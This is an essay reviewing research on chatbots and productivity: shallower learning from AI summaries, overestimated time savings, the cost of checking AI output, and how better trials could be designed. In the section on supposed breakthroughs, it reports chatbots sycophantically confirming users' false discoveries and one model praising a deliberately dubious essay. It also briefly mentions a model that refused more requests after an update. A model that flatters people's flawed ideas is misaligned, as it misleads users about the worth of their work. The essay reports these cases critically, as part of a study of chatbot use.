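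*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the ChatGPT users spent less time learning, put less thought into their advice, and felt that it was less their own. Their advice was also shorter than the web searchers' and more similar from person to person.

Melumad and Yun gave another 1,979 people the same facts, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary, to rule out the possibility that the web searchers had simply found more information. The summary still led to shallower advice. The result also held when one group used ordinary Google results and the other used Google's AI Overview. Adding links to ChatGPT's answers made little difference, perhaps because only about one in four of the roughly 800 people in that experiment clicked on any, as Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports.

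Readers noticed the difference too. infoDOCKET (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how the writers had researched it. They found the advice from chatbot users less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

These results are consistent, but the measures are indirect. Melumad and Yun relied on participants' reports, readers' ratings of the advice and comparisons of the texts, and didn't test how much anyone knew about gardening. Originality is also a doubtful measure of gardening advice, since good advice on when to water seedlings should be much the same from everyone. And samples this large can reveal even small differences, so the effects may be small despite being consistent.

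Chatbot users also reported learning fewer new things, so people in these experiments didn't mistake easy reading for deep understanding. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which students may have made that mistake. Undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement with their studies but scored lower on a test than students who used traditional methods.

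Several studies found that chatbots help people learn. In *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (2024), chatbot users learned more of a subject's key concepts than people who used other sources, and what they learned was no less accurate, but people who read books remembered more. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025), students' answers were more accurate on average after using a chatbot than after using web search. *The calculator analogy* summarises four large reviews from 2025 that combined many studies and found mostly positive effects on knowledge and achievement.

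Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured. People can learn the main concepts of a subject quickly from a summary, and a test of those concepts will show this. Weighing up sources and deciding what matters takes more effort, and a summary lets people skip it. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) asked 91 university students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen and justify a recommendation, using either ChatGPT 3.5 or Google. The ChatGPT users found the work less demanding but went into less depth. The model is now very old, but a finished summary is still easy to read.

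Someone who needs only an answer may lose nothing by not understanding how it was reached. A gardener can use the date of the last frost without knowing how anyone worked it out, and Melumad accepts that chatbots are fine for quick factual questions. The advice experiments may also exaggerate the loss, since a friend who wanted advice could have asked ChatGPT directly.

The objection is weaker when a person has to apply the answer to their own situation. Suppose the gardener's tomato leaves are turning yellow, and the gardener asks only how often to water the plants. The chatbot gives a correct schedule for healthy plants, but these are yellow because the soil is waterlogged. Someone who had read around the subject might know that too much water can cause yellow leaves, and realise that the schedule would make things worse. However, someone searching the web could also stop at the first page,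 and a good chatbot might mention waterlogging if the gardener mentioned the leaves.

People can also spoil a good answer because they don't understand it. The technology specialists at IG Group removed the parts of an AI's draft that would have attracted customers, because they didn't know what those parts were for. So understanding matters less when people can use an answer as it is than when they have to adapt it or notice that they asked the wrong question.

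### Developers who thought they were faster

The best-known comparison of perceived and measured time involved highly technical users and AI tools from early 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced software developers, who listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Most of the developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 (2024), according to Platformer.

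The developers expected AI to speed them up, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. When METR asked them afterwards, they thought AI had made them roughly 20% faster, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points. The result doesn't show that chatbots slow down beginners, who have much more to gain from help, but it does show that these professionals couldn't tell whether AI had made them faster or slower at familiar work.

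METR began a new experiment with newer tools in August 2025, using ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones, but neither estimate is precise enough to rule out no effect. Both are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without, and leaving out tasks like these lowers the estimated gain. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

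Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

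People can work much faster without producing much more of value if AI leads them to do different work. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of some data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but the project didn't much need it. The shop owner's report on online sellers is a more extreme case. If an analyst would have needed three days to write it, the owner can honestly say they saved three days, even though the report was useless.

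### Felt and measured time among the public

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, compared expected and measured time for ordinary US adults using GPT-4o (a 2024 model). The tasks took less than five minutes and included adding 27 and 56, summarising a very short story and writing a thank-you message. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and a largely separate group did them with or without AI:

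| | Expected | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their own speed well but thought AI would be twice as fast as it was. On the easier half of the tasks, people took 10 seconds longer with AI than without it. Those with AI had to use it on every task, and they spent an average of 49 seconds writing requests and 38 seconds on the responses.

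When Yu and colleagues let participants choose whether to use AI, they used it for 38% of the easier tasks, such as adding 27 and 56. Another group had predicted only 20%. The chat window was right below the answer box, which may have tempted people who wouldn't have opened a chatbot on their own.

The misjudgement may come partly from confusing ease with speed. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found in a related study of 1,237 people that AI made the tasks feel easier without making them faster overall. This explanation isn't certain, because in another of the paper's experiments, people who chose to use AI reported slightly more effort than those who didn't. On one logic problem, people expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but they took almost two minutes longer with it because GPT-4o's long answers were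 hard to follow.

Experience didn't correct the mistake. In another experiment, some people did two tasks with AI and others did two without it, then everyone could choose whether to use AI for the next tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. The BCG consultants also overrated GPT-4's abilities after using it. But two tasks are very little experience, and people may judge better after months of regular use.

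AI does save time on some longer tasks. In the study of 1,237 people, the harder tasks took about 26 seconds less with AI. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomized trial of Figma Make, which produces designs from written requests, people with access to the tool finished a set of design tasks about 15 minutes, or 27%, sooner. The BCG consultants were also measurably faster on two of their three tasks. So someone who feels that a chatbot has saved an hour on a long job may well be right, though Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that they may spend part of that hour checking and correcting the work later.

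People report smaller savings when asked about their working hours. In a survey for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), people who had used generative AI in the past week said it cut their working time by 3.8% on average. About half reported almost no change, and a few said their work took longer. These savings are much smaller than those from tripling one's speed, but the survey covered all kinds of workers, many of whom probably used AI for only a small part of the week.

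Researchers don't seem to have compared the time non-technical users feel they save with the measured time saved on research that takes hours. Evidence from small tasks gives reason to doubt users' sense of having saved time, but it can't show how far off that sense might be after an afternoon's work on a real problem.

### What makes confidence more accurate

A warning improves people's judgement only if it makes them less confident in wrong answers while they stay confident in right ones. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) shows how difficult this is. People who judged claims with AI help were too confident when they were wrong, averaging above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Showing them explanations for both sides of a claim, instead of passages retrieved from sources, made them less confident in their wrong judgements but also in their right ones.

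Changing how the chatbot expresses its confidence has worked better. Smyth reports that when researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at judging how accurate the answers were and at telling right answers from wrong ones. This requires the model's estimate of its own reliability to be fairly accurate, and the company to let users see that estimate.

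*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* tested a more visible signal, using colours to mark the parts of an AI search tool's answers that might be wrong. People who saw the colours noticed wrong information much more often and made more accurate decisions. The colours gave them something like an expert's own sense that something is wrong.

Training people to monitor their own thinking has had less success. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested such feedback in an experiment with 704 people. The feedback reduced their reliance on AI, but they became no better at predicting their scores on a later test or at telling which of their answers were correct. People in every group, with or without AI, had slightly underestimated their scores, so there was no overconfidence to correct.

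The methods that worked help people judge whether a statement is true. If every figure in the shop owner's report were correct, a tool that coloured doubtful claims would leave all twelve pages unmarked, and the owner might trust the plan even more.

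## How to tell a real gain from misdirected output

A chatbot can cut a four-hour job to one hour and still leave someone no better off, if the result is useless or a mistake in it wastes a day later on. A fair comparison with working alone divides the useful results by all the hours they cost:

useful results per hour = *qa* / (*T* + *V* + (1 − *qa*)(1 − *d*)*L*)

Here *q* is the chance that the person asks the right question, and *a* is the chance that the answer is right when the question is, so *qa* is the chance of a useful result. *T* and *V* are the hours spent working and checking. An attempt fails with probability 1 − *qa*, and the person misses the failure with probability 1 − *d*. A missed failure wastes *L* hours, which the shop owner might spend setting up a loyalty card that can't bring back customers who came for candles.

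The following numbers are invented. Someone who works alone succeeds 60% of the time, spends 4 hours working and checking, catches half of their failures and loses 6 hours to each one they miss. They get 0.6 ÷ (4 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 6) = 0.115 useful results per hour, or one every 8.7 hours. With a chatbot, working and checking take only 1 hour, and a missed failure still costs 6:

| | Right question (*q*) | Right answer (*a*) | Failures caught (*d*) | Useful results per hour | Hours per useful result |
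| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working alone | 0.6 for both together | | 0.5 | 0.115 | 8.7 |
| With a chatbot | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.113 | 8.8 |
| The same, with better checking | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.271 | 3.7 |
| The same, with perfect answers | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.135 | 7.4 |
| The same, with better questions | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.400 | 2.5 |

The chatbot user in the second row finishes each job four times as fast but gains nothing. Because the chatbot's answers are already good, this user would benefit far more from asking better questions than from getting perfect answers. If the user nearly always asked the right question and the chatbot was right half the time, a better model would help more.

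In the second row, the person asks the wrong question in 50% of attempts and gets a wrong answer to the right question in another 5%. Someone who caught every factual error but never doubted the question would catch only one failure in eleven, close to the 0.1 in the table.

The person will probably see it very differently, because a failure they don't notice looks like a success to them. If they count every result they didn't reject, they get 0.945 results an hour with the chatbot and 0.2 working alone, so they could sincerely report that the chatbot makes them almost five times as productive.

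The comparison depends heavily on how much time a missed failure wastes. If it wastes one hour instead of six, the chatbot user in the second row gets about twice as many useful results per hour as the person working alone. The advantage disappears at about 5.8 hours. So even careless use of a chatbot can make sense when little is at stake, as in choosing a recipe, but can be a bad idea for a more serious decision such as choosing a hospital.

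The formula simplifies by treating all useful results as equally valuable and partial results as worthless. It also assumes that a caught failure loses only the time already spent, and that checking never makes anyone throw away a good result. *L* is an average, so it can hide a small chance of disaster. The formula treats checking time and the chance of catching a failure as independent, although longer checks usually catch more. In the example, raising *d* from 0.1 to 0.8 would be worth up to 2.3 extra hours of checking.

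Some work wouldn't be done at all without AI, so there is no unaided version to compare it with. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026), a study of engineers, collected 44 substantive descriptions of work people had done only because they had an AI agent. More than a third involved code or a subject they didn't know, and only one person said the work would have happened anyway, more slowly. It makes little sense to ask how much time AI saved on the other 43, which were worth doing if the results were worth the hours they took.

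### What checking costs

In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, 2026), a November essay, Karen Feigh of Georgia Tech explains why checking AI output is hard. Someone writing a report usually knows when it's finished, but someone checking one doesn't know when to stop, because they don't know whether it contains a mistake, where it might be or what kind. If they find one, they have to correct it and check again. Feigh also cites research in which an AI's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones, where they needed the help most.

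Feigh argues that the speed of a first draft is an incomplete measure of productivity. The essay cites real gains in office work, and Feigh says the evidence doesn't establish a universal burden of checking. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, overstates the essay by reporting it as showing that errors erase any productivity gains from AI.

Lijo gives the example of two analysts who use AI to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in 6 minutes without checking it. The second analyst spends less time on the brief, but someone still has to deal with the two wrong figures left in it.

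In an experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 (a 2023 model) handled it badly. Without GPT-4, 84.5% of the consultants got the right answer, in an average of 37.7 minutes. With GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts, 60% got it right, in an average of 26.2 minutes. Lijo calculates that GPT-4 was worth using only if catching and undoing a wrong answer later took less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time. The results don't describe ordinary work, because the task was chosen to make GPT-4 fail, but the consultants couldn't tell that from the task.

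Checking also limits how much a faster model can help. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI tested AI models on professional tasks and announced that they were roughly 100 times as fast as human experts. According to Lijo, the experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt, while GPT-5 (2025) took about 4.5 minutes to make one. An expert who reviews every attempt can therefore work at most 404 ÷ (4.5 + 109) = 3.6 times as fast, even if every attempt is good. When the expert also has to redo the bad ones from scratch, *GDPval* reports a speedup of only 1.12 to 1.39 times.

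*The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated companies, concludes that a tool is worth using when checking its output takes much less work than producing it by hand, as with copying details out of documents. The tool isn't worth using when checking takes nearly as much work as making the decision. Non-technical users will run into this on more tasks than specialists do, because checking could require them to learn the subject or pay someone who knows it.

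People also have to decide how much to check, which depends on how often they think the chatbot is wrong. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026), which checked briefs of nine figures each and could look up every figure in the original filings. In one part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer this, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that only 3% had one, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure afterwards. The experiment didn't test people, although it's easy to imagine a person making the same choice.

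A good track record is weaker evidence than it feels. At the usual 95% confidence level, someone who has checked 20 answers and found no mistakes can't rule out an error rate as high as 14%. By the rule Lijo uses, it takes about 300 checks without a mistake to be reasonably sure the rate is below 1%. Even that result would apply only to similar tasks and to mistakes the person could recognise, so 300 accurate answers are little evidence that the person asked the right questions.

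### Where the saved time goes

Some of the best evidence from real workplaces comes from Denmark, where researchers could link surveys to official records of pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reported that chatbots saved an average of 3% of working time, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week, but found no significant effect on earnings or hours.

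*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) updates the research with a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and office clerks. It still rules out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, even among people who used chatbots daily or reported substantial gains.

The savings could still have been real despite these results. About 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other work, which would leave their hours unchanged, and people don't automatically earn more when they get more done. But the records also don't show whether that other work was useful. The survey is from late 2024, so it doesn't cover the models of 2026.

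People who had adopted chatbots were more likely to have changed occupation, especially into IT support and office jobs that don't require formal qualifications. We would expect this if chatbots help people work beyond their training, but people who adopt new tools early may also be more willing to change jobs.

Chatbots also created work. Among users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 12% said chatbots had increased their workload. Reviewing quality and dealing with ethics and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also had new work, mostly because of their students' use of AI.

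Other surveys report much larger time savings. Glean, which sells workplace AI, surveyed 6,000 office workers, who said AI saved them 11 hours a week and took 6.4 hours to supervise and correct, according to rawveg's *Botsitting*. It isn't clear whether they had already subtracted the 6.4 hours. If they hadn't, the net saving was only 4.6 hours. Both survey figures are also the workers' own estimates, which can be far from the measured time.

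### When other people do the checking

Misdirected output can waste other people's time when the user passes it on. Researchers at Stanford and BetterUp, a coaching company, coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but doesn't move a task forward, as Fortune (2025) reports. In their survey of 1,150 full-time US employees, 40% had received some in the previous month, and each case took nearly two hours to sort out, according to Quartz's *You've been workslopped*. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that respondents classed 15.4% of the work content they received as workslop.

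These are recipients' estimates, and recipients often have to guess whether a colleague used AI. Irritating examples are also easy to remember. And people sent each other useless reports before chatbots, so the survey doesn't show how much of the wasted time is new.

Later research supports the point that some of the time saved is only shifted to other people. In a survey for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 people (18.9%) said AI use had shifted work to others. Some had received AI-written documents with a note asking them to verify the contents, and one complained that the sender was "subcontracting the work to ME". In *The AI Era's Lines of Code*, 55% of the 299 engineers who answered said they handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. The study asked the engineers how much time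 their own tools saved, so their answers leave out these hours. A company that adds up its employees' savings will therefore overestimate the total time saved.

AI errors can also reach clients. In *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, Lockey and Gillespie (2025) found that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. They also describe Deloitte Australia's A$440,000 report for the federal government, which contained multiple AI-generated errors and led Deloitte to apologise.

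*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a worker who decides whether to use AI and how carefully to check its output. The worker weighs their own effort against their own losses, which may be smaller than the employer's. In the model, AI makes people who are good at checking more valuable, while people who are bad at it sensibly check less and give their employer worse work than before. The paper doesn't measure real workers, but its result fits the sceptic's view that the gains go to people who could already judge the work.

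The burden of checking often falls on specialists. Tate and Yang (2026), in *Like drinking from a firehose*, warn that if expert reviewers resign, less experienced colleagues may replace them and approve AI-generated work more quickly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the problem will grow because the cost of producing work is falling faster than the cost of checking it.

Someone doing research for themselves, like the shop owner, bears the burden of the work, the checking and any mistakes, and so has every reason to check. But the shop owner has no colleague who might read the report and ask about the candles.

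### Tests a user can run

**Writing down the need first makes the output easier to check.** Before opening a chatbot, the shop owner could write, "Sales fell by $6,000, and I want to know where the money went." A useful answer would name a cause that the owner could confirm in the records or the stockroom. The report on online sellers would fail that test. The note should describe what happened without explaining it. An owner who writes "I need to win customers back from online sellers" has already assumed the cause and is still asking the wrong question.

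**Users can ask the chatbot what a specialist would want to know.** Instead of requesting a plan, the owner could ask, "What would an accountant want to know before answering this?" A good reply would include whether the fall affected all products or only some. The user has to answer these questions before asking for a solution, because chatbots often put questions and advice in the same message.

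A user can check an answer by turning memory off, opening a new chat, and giving it the need and the original records but not the earlier chatbot's conclusions. If the new answer gives a different cause, at least one of the two is wrong. Agreement is only mild reassurance, because similar models can make the same mistake.

The best way to test a chatbot's explanation is to check something outside the chatbot that would look different if the explanation were wrong. If online sellers were taking the shop's customers, sales would probably have fallen across many products, but the till records show that most of the loss came from one line of candles. Checking the report's market figures would be a much worse test, because they could be correct whether or not the explanation is right.

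It helps to describe the need to someone who knows the field and ask whether they would have asked the same question, before showing them the chatbot's answer. For example, a retailer could say "check your stock first" in ten seconds but might need an hour to criticise a chatbot's twelve-page plan.

The evidence for these tests is uneven:

| Test | Relevant evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Write down the need | Indirect and weak. Training people to keep their assumptions out of requests didn't detectably improve their final answers |
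| Ask what a specialist would ask | Good for medical symptoms. Chatbots that asked questions were more accurate than one that let the user lead |
| Try a fresh session | Good for facts scattered over a conversation, which chatbots handle better when they get them all at once. Mostly anecdotal for false theories |
| Check one consequence | Promising, but from AI reviewers. They caught 32% of planted errors when they could look up one figure and all of them when they could look up nine |
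| Ask someone who knows the field | Indirect. Physicians diagnosed difficult simulated cases more accurately than AI models did on average |

None of these results comes from ordinary users running the tests on their own problems. The first and last tests are the most likely to expose a wrong question, but they have the least direct support. The case for them rests largely on how experienced professionals work and on how little time the tests take. In the invented example with a chatbot and weak checking, a test that raised the chance of having the right question only from 0.5 to 0.6 would be worth doing even if it took up to an hour and a quarter.

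The tests are more useful when a mistake would be serious or hard to notice, or when the user is about to act on a long report. They aren't worth running on every question. Someone looking up the boiling point of ethanol, for example, has little need to write down what would count as success.

### A checklist for supposed breakthroughs

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* adapts some of these ideas for people who believe they have made a discovery. Eggsyntax posted it on the online forum LessWrong in 2025. Its warning signs, several of which were present in Allan Brooks's case, include a long conversation in which a chatbot confirms the breakthrough, new terminology, and experts who don't reply.

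The first step is to give a written account of the idea to a leading model that hasn't discussed it before, with memory off. The checklist supplies a prompt that doesn't say whose idea it is. The prompt asks whether the work is valid and new and whether the mathematics is correct, and it mentions that some people have wrongly believed they were doing original research. Users should decide how much weight to give the answer before they see it. They should also avoid showing a critical answer to the original chatbot, which may persuade them to dismiss the criticism.

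The second step is to state a precise hypothesis that could be false, publicly record a prediction, and run an experiment designed to show if the hypothesis is wrong. The person should send experts a short, modest summary only after doing this. Work in pure mathematics needs feedback from someone qualified instead of an experiment.

One of several objections in the comments was that the second step describes science too narrowly, since scientists also make observations without a hypothesis, or find simpler theories that make the same predictions as existing ones. The author largely agreed, but feared that people with false theories would seize on any exception. Leaving out exceptions seems reasonable for a short checklist, though it will wrongly discourage a few people.

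Another reader tried the first step on three 2025 models, using a deliberately dubious essay that claimed ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it, GPT-5 was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the reader's own opinion. The test shows that a fresh session can still produce flattery, though one essay can't show which model is best. The author had also found Gemini too sycophantic, and the checklist recommends only the other two.

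The third objection, and the most relevant to wrong questions, is that the checklist covers whether an idea is valid and new, but not whether it solves a problem that anyone has. One reader's example was the theory that a particular classroom has 20 people in it, which is testable, true and previously unpublished, but worthless. This reader suggested asking which field considers the problem worth solving, who works on it, and what those people would say. The author replied that importance is too subjective for a simple test.

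That may be right for science in general, but people with a practical problem can judge importance for themselves. The shop owner's report would do well on validity and novelty, because its figures are correct and it may be the first of its kind for that street. Only asking whether it meets the owner's need would show that it is misdirected.

The evidence for the checklist is informal. The author had tried the request on a number of cases, and readers tried it on a few more, but nobody in the discussion reported a trial comparing people who used it with people who didn't.

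### What a better trial would measure

Most of the trials that found large gains gave participants the question to work on, and *GDPval* also supplies its requests. To find out whether chatbots help people who bring their own problems, a trial would have to let them choose what to ask.

Suppose researchers recruit small-business owners who each have a problem they want to look into. The owners first describe what has happened and what decision they face, and hand over relevant records. The researchers then randomly give half of them a chatbot, while the other half use their usual sources but no chatbot. The records are important because the owners' descriptions may already contain a false premise. An expert who saw only a request for help with online competition couldn't know about the candles.

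Experts would then grade the results without knowing who had used a chatbot. Participants will know whether they have one, but *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners said graders can be blinded. Since chatbots have a recognisable style, the researchers might ask each owner for only two sentences giving a conclusion and a planned action.

Graders should score relevance separately from accuracy, checking first whether a result addresses the problem in the records and then whether it's correct. Lijo recommends blind audits of finished work with and without AI, which would be much better than timing alone, but defines a defect as anything the task's owner would send back. The shop owner liked the report on online sellers and wouldn't have sent it back, so it wouldn't have counted as a defect. Graders should also be free to reward unusual answers,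 which those in the Bocconi trial tended to mark down.

The researchers would have to measure all the time people spend on a task. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses expert work records that include setting up the task, writing requests, monitoring, reviewing, correcting and waiting for the AI. A trial should add the time of anyone else who checks or repairs the result. To estimate *L*, the researchers would also need to follow participants for several months to see whether they acted on the answer, whether the problem went away, and what any mistakes cost.

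Such a trial would be difficult to run because it would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in useful results from 60% to 45%, the rates in the invented example. The 16 studies that practitioners discussed with Paskov and colleagues had a median total of 110 participants. Measuring consequences over months would cost even more.

The practitioners described other problems that would get worse in a longer trial. One said a model had begun refusing more requests partway through their work, after an unannounced update. Another expected cheating to be far more common than in a drug trial, because people in the control group can easily open a chatbot. Their suggestions included getting companies to keep a fixed version of the model available and offering an amnesty at the end so that participants could admit to cheating.

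Researchers also have to decide whether to measure how well people use chatbots today or how well they might use them after years of practice. One practitioner complained that studies often confuse the two. Training all participants first would help measure the second, but it would make the trial less representative of people who start using ChatGPT without training. Recording participants' experience with chatbots before the trial would let researchers compare beginners with regular users.

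Some practitioners wanted shared libraries of standard tasks so that research teams could split the cost and compare their results. Paskov and colleagues warn that this could push researchers towards what is easy to measure. A standard task also gives people the question, so a library would not show how often they ask the wrong one.

A cheaper option is to study companies that introduce chatbots in stages. If the order depends on something like office location or a software schedule, rather than on who is most eager, researchers can compare employees who already have access with those still waiting. The employees would be working on real problems, many of which they had defined themselves, and the company would already have records of what happened next. Experts would still have to read a sample of the work to judge whether it answered the right question.
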